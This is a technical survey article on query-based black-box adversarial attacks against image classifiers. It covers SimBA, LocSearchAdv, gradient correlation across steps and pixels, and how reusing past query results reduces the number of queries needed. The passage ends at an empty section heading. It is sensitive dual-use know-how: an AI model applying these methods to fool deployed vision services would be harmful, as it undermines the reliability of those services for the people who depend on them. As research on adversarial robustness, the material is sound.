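# Reusing Past Query Results to Guide Black-Box Attacks on Image Classifiers

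## Query-based attacks on image classifiers

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label, usually with a probability for each label it has learned. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. For example, an altered photograph of a panda still looks like a panda to a person, but the classifier labels it as another animal. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that a hardly visible perturbation (the change added to the image) could make a network misclassify it, and that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different pictures.

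A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each number in an image by 0.007 and changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large network of the time. That shift is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record on the scale GoogLeNet uses. They explained the result with a linear classifier, which computes a score by multiplying each of the n numbers in an image by a weight and adding up the results. Moving every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. An image for Inception-v3, another network that researchers often attack, holds 268,203 numbers, so at ε = 0.007 the score would move by nearly 1,900 times the average weight, although no single number changes visibly. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close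 enough to linear for the small changes to add up.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the network's gradient to decide which way to push each number in the image. The gradient is the vector that gives the rate at which the loss, a measure of the classifier's error, changes with each number. They could compute it because they had the network. An attacker who faces a classifier behind a web service can only submit an image and read the answer. Researchers call this the black-box setting, and each such exchange is a query. Some black-box attackers discard each answer once they have acted on it, while others keep earlier answers and use them to choose the next query.

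### The task and its limits

Write the image as x, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and its correct label as y. The loss L is large when the classifier does badly. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation and ε is the budget. A common choice for L is the highest probability among the wrong labels minus the probability of the right one. It turns positive at the moment the classifier's top answer becomes wrong. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong label, which usually takes more queries.

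The size of δ can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets every number move by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. A sparse limit, written ℓ0, caps the number of pixels that change but not how much each one changes. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of black-box attacks, describes ℓ∞ and ℓ2 as the usual choices.

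The choice of limit affects what an attacker would want to learn from past queries. Under ℓ∞ every number may change, so the attacker needs to learn which direction to move each one. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches only among perturbations that shift each number by exactly +ε or −ε. Under a sparse limit only a few pixels may change, so the attacker needs to learn which ones to choose. According to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), BruSLeAttack, a sparse attack from 2024, chooses them using statistics on the results of earlier pixel changes.

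### What the classifier returns

In a score-based attack, the attacker receives the classifier's probabilities or other scores along with the label, while in a label-only attack they receive only the label. Scores give the attacker much more information because they shift slightly with almost every change to the image, whereas the label changes only when the image crosses the boundary between two classes. Label-only attackers therefore tend to start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and move it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified.

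In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) compared label-only and score-based attacks on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The label-only attacks averaged between 30,000 and 123,407 queries per image, and the score-based ones between 1,283 and 28,174. The comparison is rough, because some of the figures came from other groups' papers and the attacks differed in how visible their perturbations were. Both kinds have improved since. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences, estimates that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries and label-only ones need thousands.

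Commercial services often return scores for only a few top labels. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, found just one designed for this setting, which is odd given how common such services are in practice.

### Why queries are scarce

An attacker with scores can recover the gradient by brute force. Raise the first number in the image by a small amount h, query, and divide the change in the loss by h. Do the same for the second number, and so on:

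gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ, y) − L(x, y)) / h

Here eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. This method, called finite differences, needs one query for the unaltered image and one more for each number in it. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 268,203 and one gradient takes 268,204 queries (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018, *Prior Convictions*). *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an early attack of this type, measures on both sides of each number, at +h and −h, which is more accurate but takes 536,406 queries.

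A gradient describes the classifier only near the current image, so the attacker needs a new one after each step. Chen and colleagues note that a targeted attack can take hundreds of steps. They avoided most of the queries this would require by updating a small batch of input values at a time.

Suya and colleagues note that rate limits, the cost of each query, and the wish to avoid suspicion may keep an attacker from making as many queries as an attack needs. Google Cloud's Vision service has a default quota of 1,800 label-detection requests a minute. At that rate, estimating a single finite-difference gradient for Inception-v3 would take two and a half hours. It would cost about $400 at the price Guo and colleagues quoted in 2019, $1.50 per 1,000 images.

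A rough gradient can be good enough, though. Ilyas and colleagues built gradients for 1,000 ImageNet pictures with the correct sign in a randomly chosen 20% of positions and a random sign everywhere else. A single step along such a gradient, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the pictures. The test used the true gradient, so it does not show how an attacker could get the correct signs for that 20%. Measuring a fifth of the positions by finite differences would still take over 50,000 queries, and evaluations commonly stop an attack at 10,000, so the attacker has to learn more than one entry of the gradient from each query.

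Some attackers train or download a surrogate model, a classifier they fully control, and use its gradient as a guide to the target's. When Zheng and colleagues tested 29 query-based attacks, the best performers in both the score-based and label-only groups used surrogates. This approach needs a model that resembles the target, which the attacker may not have. Every attacker has the answers to their earlier queries, however, and reusing them requires no additional queries.

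### SimBA, the simplest score-based search

Guo and colleagues proposed SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack), which never estimates a full gradient. The attacker fixes a step size s and a set of directions in which the image can change. In the simplest version, each direction changes one colour value of one pixel.

1. Query the original image and note the probability of the correct label.
2. Pick at random a direction that has not come up before.
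3. Query the image with a step of size s in that direction. If the probability of the correct label falls, keep the change and note the new probability.
4. If it does not fall, query the image with the opposite step, and keep that one if the probability falls. If neither step helps, leave the image as it was.
5. Return to step 2 until the top label is wrong or the query budget runs out.

This works because the probability of the correct class changes almost linearly over a small step, so if adding to a pixel raises it, subtracting will probably lower it. On a ResNet-50, a standard network, Guo and colleagues found that either adding or subtracting lowered the probability for 73% of single-pixel directions and 98% of smooth wave patterns spread over the whole image. The attack averages 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update.

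The directions are at right angles to one another and the attacker never draws the same one twice, so no step can undo an earlier one. The perturbation's ℓ2 length after T accepted steps of size s is therefore also simple to calculate, as s·√T. With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, the length is 4 after 400 accepted steps.

Between queries, SimBA stores the current perturbation, the latest probability and the list of directions already drawn. It uses the list only to avoid repeats, and it doesn't use the size or location of each drop in probability to choose later directions. Suppose a change to one pixel near the panda's eye takes the probability from 0.90 to 0.80, and a change to a pixel in the grass takes it from 0.80 to 0.7999. SimBA accepts both, and the next pixel is no more likely to be beside the eye than in the grass. Failed queries don't guide the search either.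 If two queries on a pixel have no effect, that is some evidence that its neighbours have low sensitivity, meaning that changes there barely move the output, yet SimBA may use two more queries on an adjacent pixel. Guo and colleagues kept the method simple on purpose and expected that refinements could still cut the number of queries dramatically.

### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of images for which the attack changes the classifier's answer within the allowed perturbation. It depends on the query budget, so a success rate without a budget means little, and a curve of success against queries is more informative than a single figure. It also depends on which images are counted. Guo and colleagues started from 1,000 images that the classifier got right, while Oe and colleagues counted all 5,000 images in their sample, including those the classifier got wrong before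 the attack. Under Oe and colleagues' rule, an attack that does nothing has a 30% success rate against a classifier that is right 70% of the time.

The other two standard measures are the mean and the median number of queries per image. The mean can be much higher than the median because a few hard images take thousands of queries each. For untargeted SimBA on ImageNet, the mean was 1,665 and the median 944. The two measures can also rank attacks differently. In targeted attacks, the wave-pattern version of SimBA had a lower median than the pixel version (4,854 against 7,038) but a higher mean (8,824 against 7,899). Authors also usually average over only the images where the attack succeeded, which makes an attack that fails on the hard ones look more efficient.

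*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) reran SimBA on newer targets, under ℓ∞ limits and a cap of 10,000 queries. Its figures appear below next to the original ones for the pixel version. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32 × 32 pixel images, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer, a more recent type of network than the others.

| Source | Target and images | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
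|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | untargeted | 98.6% | 1,665 | 944 |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | targeted | 100% | 7,899 | 7,038 |
| Krone and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | untargeted, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Krone and colleagues | Inception-v3, ImageNet | untargeted, ℓ∞ limit 0.05 | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| Krone and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | untargeted, ℓ∞ limit 0.05 | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |

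SimBA needs few queries on small images, so there is little room to reduce the number further. On ImageNet, it takes around a thousand queries for a typical image and failed on 15 to 20% of images in the 2026 runs.

### What a fuller record is good for

The first way to reduce queries is to change a whole region at once instead of a single pixel. Most later attacks do this with regions such as squares or superpixels (connected groups of pixels close in position and colour), and keep a change if the loss rises. An image has far fewer regions than pixels, so the attacker can record the result for each region and look it up later.

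If earlier answers predict later ones, an attacker can use the record of past queries in several ways. The attacker can rank regions by how much each one changed the output, revisit the highest-ranked first, and then try the areas around them, assuming that neighbouring regions behave alike. *DP-TRAE* (2025), a paper on protecting private images, builds such an attack on SimBA and calls it the Memory-Assisted Expansion Attack. The record also lets the attacker skip queries that will probably be unproductive, such as another try in a part of the image where the last several did not change the score. An attacker who estimates gradients can use the last estimate as a prior, or starting guess, for the next one and use new queries to correct it.

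## Why earlier answers predict later ones

A record of past queries helps only if the classifier responds to the next change much as it responded to earlier ones. For small changes, the gradient determines the response. If g is the gradient at the current image and the attacker adds a change δ, the loss moves by approximately

L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y) ≈ Σ gᵢ·δᵢ

If the attacker shifts every pixel value in a region by ε, the loss changes by roughly ε times the sum of the gradient's entries in that region. Each score-based query therefore estimates that sum. Past estimates remain useful if the gradient changes slowly from step to step. They also help predict the gradient in untested regions if neighbouring entries are similar. Ilyas and colleagues tested both conditions.

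### From one step to the next

For the first test they attacked 1,000 random ImageNet images with natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that queries random offsets around the image and averages them, weighted by the loss, to estimate the gradient. The attacker steps along the estimate and repeats. At each point on this path they also computed the true gradient, and they compared it with the true gradient at the next point by cosine similarity:

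cos(gₜ, gₜ₊₁) = (gₜ · gₜ₊₁) / (‖gₜ‖₂ · ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Two random vectors the size of an Inception-v3 image typically have a similarity within about 0.002 of zero. Successive gradients had a similarity of about 0.9.

To a first approximation, a step of fixed ℓ2 length raises the loss in proportion to the cosine between the step and the gradient. An attacker who knew the previous gradient exactly and reused it would therefore get about 90% of the increase from following the new gradient, without using any queries to estimate the new one. Real attackers have only an estimate of the previous gradient, so they get less.

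Entries in the record become less useful as they age. If each step turned the gradient in a new direction, unrelated to earlier turns, its similarity to the original gradient after n steps would be about 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.59 after five steps and 0.35 after ten. This is only a rough estimate because Ilyas and colleagues compared only adjacent steps.

They also repeated the test with larger steps and found that successive gradients were still correlated when the steps had an ℓ2 length of 4.0, a typical limit for the whole perturbation. Attacks that change the image a little at a time take many steps to reach that length (hundreds of accepted steps for SimBA), so an answer from early in the attack may still carry some information much later.

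### From one pixel to its neighbours

The second test used 5,000 ImageNet images. Ilyas and colleagues divided each gradient into square tiles of k × k pixels and replaced every entry by the mean of its tile, treating the three colours separately. They then computed the cosine between this averaged gradient, ḡ, and the original. Because averaging over tiles is a projection, the formula simplifies to

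cos(g, ḡ) = ‖ḡ‖₂ / ‖g‖₂

The squared cosine is therefore the share of the gradient's squared length that remains after averaging. It would be 1 for a gradient that was constant within each tile, and about 1/k for a gradient of unrelated random entries, or 0.17 for tiles of six pixels.

Ilyas and colleagues describe the measured similarity as relatively high even for large tiles. The bandit attack they built on these measurements uses tiles six pixels on a side, which cuts the number of unknowns for Inception-v3 from 268,203 to about 7,500.

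The test compares pixels inside a tile, whereas an attacker who searches around a sensitive region needs neighbouring tiles to be alike. The test also gives evidence about neighbouring tiles, because a 12-pixel tile is made of four six-pixel tiles. If those four had unrelated averages, merging them would halve the cosine, so a cosine that falls slowly as the tiles grow is evidence that adjacent tiles are alike.

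In another respect the test is stricter than the attacker needs. Two adjacent pixels can both affect the loss strongly but in opposite directions, so their effects can average to zero. That pair is still useful to an attacker who only wants to know where to make changes. Knowing the sign also tells the attacker which way to change each pixel, which can save queries. SimBA tries one sign and then the other, so if exactly one works, it needs 1.5 queries on average. If a neighbour's result predicted the right sign 80% of the time, the average would fall to 1.2.

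### Smooth images and overlapping filters

Nearby pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that a network trained on such images learns features with the same property, and illustrates how the gradient loses structure when the images and features lack this property.

Convolution adds to this. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and outputs a weighted sum at each position. In one dimension, with filter weights w₁ to wₖ, the output is yᵢ = Σ wₗ·xᵢ₋ₗ₊₁, and two adjacent outputs share all but one of their inputs. *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (2021) uses this to show that neighbouring outputs can be correlated even when the input is pure noise. For independent inputs of variance σ², the covariance works out as

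Cov(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁) = σ² · Σ wₗ·wₗ₊₁

With three equal filter weights, the correlation between neighbouring outputs is 2/3. The gradient passes back through the same filters in reverse, so each pixel's gradient entry is a weighted sum over the outputs it fed into. Adjacent pixels feed into nearly the same outputs, so their entries overlap in the same way. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced an attack that changes randomly placed squares, and it cites the structure of convolutional filters as the reason for using squares.

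Pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network, affect the gradient differently depending on their type. Average pooling shares the gradient equally among the values in a small window, while max pooling passes all of it to the largest value, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced the fine-grained noise in a ResNet-50's gradients largely to max pooling. The noise rose sharply at each max-pooling layer, even in an untrained network, and fell when they used average pooling instead.

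Filters that move two pixels at a time can have a similar effect. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves in steps of two over a 16 × 16 image. The gradient of the summed output is +1 at three pixels in every 2 × 2 block and −1 at the fourth. One pixel's gradient therefore predicts its neighbor's poorly, but every block sums to 2, so one block's sum predicts the next exactly. The cosine between this gradient and its tiled version is 0.5.

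That example helps explain why gradient maps look noisy while queries on whole regions give orderly answers. Muzellec and colleagues tested this on real networks. They used the gradient to predict how a ResNet-50's output would change under a perturbation, then repeated the prediction as they removed more and more of the gradient's fine detail. The error stayed close to that of the full gradient, while shuffled, random and all-zero gradients gave larger errors. They found similar results for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and for a vision transformer.

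### Large steps and adversarially trained models

The estimate at the start of this section ignores the gradient's own change over the step, and the resulting error grows roughly with the square of the step's ℓ2 length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured how well the approximation holds by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η within the budget:

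alignment = average of cos(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x + η, y))

In adversarial training, developers train a classifier on perturbed images to make it harder to fool. One version takes less computation because it makes each perturbation in a single gradient step. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the alignment of a ResNet-18 trained this way fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the training data. In a much smaller network with four filters, a single filter caused the drop, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

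A record of queries to the collapsed ResNet-18 would be out of date almost immediately. Developers have a strong reason to avoid the collapse, though, because the network's accuracy under a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), fell from 40.1% to zero when it collapsed. In PGD, an attacker with full access to the network takes repeated gradient steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one.

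Adversarial training that works as intended can also make gradients at successive attack steps less similar. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD attacks on small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothes, with 3,000 images per network. At the first step, the similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.758 for a network adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for one trained at ε = 0.2. In the second network, the similarity varied widely between images at that step and rose over later steps. In the ordinarily trained network, it started at a moderate value and declined during the attack.

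| Source | Classifier | Gradients compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | standard ImageNet classifier | successive steps of an NES attack | about 0.9 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, before the collapse | image and a random point within 8/255 | 0.95 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | the same network after the collapse | image and a random point within 8/255 | 0.05 |
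| Durgule | small network, adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 | successive gradients, first PGD step | 0.758 |
| Durgule | small network, adversarially trained at ε = 0.2 | successive gradients, first PGD step | 0.198 |

Step size probably accounts for some of the gap between the first row and the last two. Durgule's steps changed each pixel by up to 0.025. A step of ℓ2 length 4.0, the longest that Ilyas and colleagues tried, changes each pixel value in an Inception-v3 image by about 0.008 if it spreads evenly. Fashion-MNIST networks are also very small. Still, the 0.9 figure comes from standard training and modest steps, and an attacker shouldn't expect it against a hardened classifier, especially early in an attack.

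Adversarial training seems to have the opposite effect in space, making gradients smoother across the image. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) used a Fourier transform to separate gradients into coarse and fine patterns, then computed the share of the log-scaled spectrum in the finer half of the frequencies. The share averaged about 0.48 for standard models and 0.28 for adversarially trained ones. Random noise, which has a flat spectrum, would give about 0.5, so by this measure a standard model's gradient is hardly smoother than noise. But the logarithm reduces the weight of the strong coarse components that matter most to an attacker who changes whole regions, so the measure is better for ranking models than for judging whether tiling will work.

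Smooth gradients can follow the edges in an image instead of forming round blobs. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compared the size of the gradient at each pixel with the strength of the image's edges there. The correlation was strongly positive for adversarially trained models and weakly negative for others. An adversarially trained classifier's sensitive pixels should therefore tend to lie along outlines, so a search that spreads equally in all directions from a sensitive region would waste queries on either side of the outline.

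### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each one into a vector, or token, by multiplying it by a matrix E. The gradient with respect to the pixels in patch p is therefore Eᵀhₚ, where hₚ is the gradient with respect to that patch's token. No filter spans the border between two patches, so the argument from shared inputs fails there. Neighbouring patches have similar gradients only as far as the rest of the network responds similarly to their tokens.

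Patch and window borders show up in gradient maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared two ResNets with a vision transformer and found a visible patch structure in the transformer's maps, with values that often looked uniform within a patch. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) describes grid-like artefacts that come from the patch step and from attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) examines Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, and reports a fine texture aligned with those windows, though only as a visual observation.

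This makes the patch a natural region for an attacker to change if the tiles line up with the patches, since a tile that crosses a patch border mixes two measurements. The attacker usually doesn't know the patch size, so the PAR attack from *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* (2021), which records how sensitive each patch is, starts with large patches.

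Most comparisons suggest that transformers respond to coarser patterns than convolutional networks, which would favour large regions. *The Scissors Effect* gives a fine-detail share of 0.37 for ViT-B/16 and 0.55 for ResNet-50. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found convolutional networks more sensitive to fine-grained perturbations. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) attributes the damage from adversarial examples mainly to middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, and to low and middle frequencies in transformers.

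*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports conflicting evidence. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it found that small perturbations that fool a ViT-B/16 spread across the whole frequency spectrum, while those that fool a ResNet-50 lie at low frequencies. Some of these studies measured gradients and others measured finished perturbations, so they may disagree less than they appear to. Running the tile test on a transformer would answer the question more directly.

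Adversarial training also appears to make the perturbations for transformers coarser. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), perturbations for a standard ViT-B/16 on ImageNet relied more on middle frequencies than those for an adversarially trained one.

### How rough the map can be

A rough map can be enough. In the experiment from the previous section, one step with only a fifth of the gradient's signs set correctly fooled the classifier on most images.

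The linear approximation explains why so little is enough. Suppose that a share p of the signs is correct and the attacker picks the others by coin flip. The coin flips help as often as they hurt and cancel on average, so the expected rise in the loss is

ε · p · Σ |gᵢ|

That experiment used p = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, so this equals the rise from a perfect gradient at ε = 0.01. A shift of 0.01 is larger than the one Goodfellow and colleagues needed to change GoogLeNet's classification.

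Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, reproduced the experiment on ImageNet and extended it to CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they set the signs of the largest 30% of gradient entries correctly, the classifiers misclassified about 70% of images in each dataset.

These results used an ε of 0.05, or nearly 13/255, which is well above the 8/255 that many evaluations allow. Ilyas and colleagues also counted misclassifications among 1,000 random images, some of which the classifier may have gotten wrong before the attack. One rough step would achieve much less against a hardened model.

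Tiling reduces the number of queries needed to make a rough map. Measuring a fifth of the 7,500 six-pixel tiles takes about 1,500 queries, while measuring a fifth of the individual entries takes more than 50,000. The tiled map is somewhat less useful per entry, because signs within a tile partly cancel.

An attacker may not find a few decisive regions. Ilyas and colleagues decomposed the gradients for 5,000 ImageNet images in three ways and measured how much of the squared length the largest components held. None of the decompositions was markedly sparse. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly likewise found that the magnitudes of the gradient's entries cluster together. When sensitivity is spread widely, an attacker can miss most of it and still succeed, but some regions may stand out only a little from the rest. Summing the entries within each region could sharpen the contrast, because regions whose entries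 share a sign would have larger totals than regions whose entries cancel.

### What a search around a sensitive region saves

Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that an attacker divides an image into a square grid of regions and that 10% of them are sensitive. Choosing regions at random takes 1/0.10 = 10 trials on average to find a sensitive one. If 40% of a sensitive region's neighbours are also sensitive, searching among those neighbours takes 1/0.40 = 2.5 trials on average, a quarter as many.

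The fourfold figure leaves out the roughly 10 trials the attacker needs to find a first sensitive region at random. Testing all eight of its neighbours takes eight more trials and finds 3.2 more sensitive regions on average. The total is 18 trials for 4.2 regions, or 4.3 trials per region, so the saving over random choice is a little more than twofold.

The attacker also runs out of sensitive neighbours. If three of the eight neighbours are sensitive and the attacker finds two of them in the first three trials, only one of the remaining five is sensitive, a rate of 20%. Once the attacker finds that one, the rate is zero, but the attacker doesn't know this and may keep testing.

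Testing the neighbours of each new find has limited benefit because the neighbourhoods overlap. A find that shares a side with the first region has only three untested neighbours, and one that touches it at a corner has five.

If the attacker instead searches a wider area from the start, a smaller share of the regions in it is sensitive. The table is based on the assumption that the 40% rate holds only for the eight adjacent regions and that the rate beyond them is 10%. The attacker tests the whole area in random order.

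| Area searched around the first find | Regions in the area | Sensitive regions expected | Trials per find within the area | Trials per find, including the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one ring | 8 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| two rings | 24 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| three rings | 48 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| whole image, at random | all | 10% | 10 | 10 |

Searching outwards ring by ring avoids part of the loss, because the attacker reaches the best regions first and can stop when new finds become rare.

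The saving depends more on the ratio between the two rates than on the neighbours' rate alone. If 30% of all regions were sensitive and the neighbours' rate were still 40%, random choice would need 3.3 trials on average and the neighbourhood search 2.5. That would save only a quarter of the trials, without counting those needed to find the first sensitive region. An attacker who is allowed to change every pixel, against a classifier whose sensitivity is widely spread, could well be closer to this case than to the first.

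## Recording which regions matter and searching around them

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, built an early black-box attack that tests the neighbours of pixels that have already had a large effect. They first tried a cruder attack, which set one random pixel to an extreme value and checked whether the label changed. On the small images of CIFAR-10, nearly 80% of randomly chosen pixels could each change the label alone if the new value was extreme enough, but those values lay far outside the range an image can hold. To fool a classifier with a valid image, the attacker has to make smaller changes to more pixels, and therefore has to choose the pixels well.

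In LocSearchAdv, a score-based attack, the attacker tests pixels one at a time, changes the few that matter most, and then tests the pixels around them.

### How LocSearchAdv works

With the settings that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan used, the attack runs as follows.

1. Choose 10% of the image's pixels at random as candidates.
2. For each candidate, make a copy of the current image with an extreme value at that one pixel. Query the copy and note the probability of the correct label.
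3. Pick the t = 5 candidates that gave the lowest probability.
4. Change those five pixels in the image itself.
5. Query the image, and stop if its label is now wrong.
6. Draw a square around each of the five pixels, reaching d = 5 pixels in every direction. The pixels inside the squares are the next candidates. Return to step 2, for up to 150 rounds.

The attacker skips any pixel they changed in the last 30 rounds, so the search can't keep returning to the same few places.

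Steps 2 and 4 change a pixel differently. For the test, the attacker replaces each colour value with a number of size p, keeping the original sign. They raise p when the classifier stays confident and lower it when the probability drops below about 0.3. For the real change, the attacker multiplies each colour value by 1.5 and wraps the result around if it leaves the valid range. If values run from −2 to 2, for example, 1.6 becomes 2.4 and wraps around to −1.6, while 0.4 only rises to 0.6. The attacker therefore assumes that pixels where an extreme value matters are also pixels where the milder change will matter.

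Anyone implementing the attack from the published pseudocode should check the sorting order, which appears to be reversed. The pseudocode sorts the copies by descending probability and takes the first five, which would select the pixels with the least effect. But the accompanying text says that larger falls in probability are more useful, and *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the attack as keeping the image with the lowest probability.

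### What the search costs

An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so the first round takes about 5,000 queries before the attacker has changed anything. Each later round takes at most (2d)²·t = 500 queries, plus one to check the label. Over R rounds on an image of width w and height h, the limit is

queries ≤ 0.1·w·h + (R − 1)·(2d)²·t + R

which comes to just under 80,000 for 150 rounds. The formula slightly understates the worst case. A square that reaches five pixels in every direction is 11 pixels wide and holds 121 pixels, so five squares that don't overlap hold 605 candidates.

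Most attacks end well before the limit. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report running times but not query counts, so the typical number of queries has to be estimated from the number of changed pixels. On VGG CNN-S, an older convolutional network, successful attacks changed 0.43% of the pixels on average, or about 216. At five pixels a round, and if no pixel was picked twice, that takes 43 rounds and at most 26,000 queries. Overlap between the squares would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot, but the first round alone uses three times the 1,665 queries that SimBA averaged on ImageNet. *BreakingBED* (2021), which covers attacks on compact networks, describes the method as simple to implement but computationally intensive, and GenAttack, which evolves perturbations with a genetic algorithm, as faster.

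The two attacks have different limits, however. SimBA can change any number of pixels slightly, whereas LocSearchAdv can change at most 750 pixels, but each by a lot.

### How often it succeeds

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan give the classifier's error rate before and after the attack. The second figure includes images that the classifier got wrong from the start. The success rate on the images it originally got right is

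(error after − error before) / (100 − error before)

The table applies this to five of their networks. SVHN contains images of house-number digits, and STL-10 contains 96 × 96 pixel photographs.

| Images | Network | Error before | Error after | Success on correctly classified images | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network-in-Network | 0.33% | 91.42% | 91% | 2.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Network-in-Network | 11.65% | 97.63% | 97% | 3.75% |
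| SVHN | Network-in-Network | 9.71% | 97.06% | 97% | 4.51% |
| STL-10 | Network-in-Network | 29.81% | 58.17% | 40% | 1.20% |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 46.40% | 72.07% | 48% | 0.55% |

The attack does much better on small images, probably in part because its settings don't change with image size. The limit of 750 pixels is 73% of a CIFAR-10 image but 1.5% of an ImageNet image. The five search squares can cover more than half of a CIFAR-10 image, so the attacker is searching nearly everywhere. On ImageNet they cover at most 1.2%. Only the results on larger images therefore test whether it helps to stay close to a sensitive pixel.

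VGG-19 was also the hardest of the four ImageNet networks to fool. After the attack, the other three misclassified 91% to 94% of images, and the attack changed less than half a percent of the pixels.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared LocSearchAdv with the single gradient step of Goodfellow and colleagues, which needs full access to the network. LocSearchAdv did better on every network trained with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values inside the network. The gradient step often failed completely on those networks. The gradient step did better on VGG-19, where it raised the error to 85%, and on the STL-10 networks without batch normalisation.

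A harder goal is to push the correct label out of the classifier's top k answers, which matters for services that return several labels at once. For a Network-in-Network trained on CIFAR-10, the error after the attack fell from 98% at k = 1 to 81%, 70% and 60% at k = 2, 3 and 4.

### Whether the search finds sensitive pixels

A saliency map ranks pixels by the size of the gradient at each one, showing which pixels the classifier's score depends on most. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan could compute these maps because they had the networks, but their attack, LocSearchAdv, never uses them. On ImageNet, over 23% of the pixels that LocSearchAdv changed were in the top tenth of the map, compared with about 10% for a random choice of pixels.

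They calculated that a gap this large would almost never arise by chance with 200 randomly chosen pixels. That calculation treats the pixels as independent, but LocSearchAdv chooses pixels in clusters, and sensitive pixels also cluster. The evidence is therefore weaker than the calculation suggests, though a gap this large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

It is harder to say how much the neighbourhood search contributed. In the first round the attacker keeps the best five of about 5,000 random pixels, which alone would favour salient ones. Running the same attack with 500 random candidates in each later round would isolate the effect of the squares, but Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan did not do this. Their test also uses the saliency map of the original image, while the attacker measures an image that changes every round, so even a good search should show some mismatch.

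More than three quarters of the changed pixels lay outside the top tenth of the map. That fits the earlier finding that an attacker can miss most of the sensitive places and still succeed.

### What LocSearchAdv forgets

After the first round, the attacker has measured the effect of about 5,000 pixels but searches around only the five best. If the sixth-best pixel lies outside the squares around those five, the attacker can reach it again only if the search drifts that way. Each square extends five pixels from its center, so the search moves at most five pixels in any direction per round. Reaching a sensitive area 100 pixels away would take at least 20 rounds, and the candidates along the way might have little effect.

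The query record covers a single round. The attacker knows where the last five useful pixels were, but has no list of other promising places to return to when the current area stops yielding useful pixels. A longer record would provide that list without extra queries, because the attacker has already made the measurements.

### The memory-assisted expansion attack

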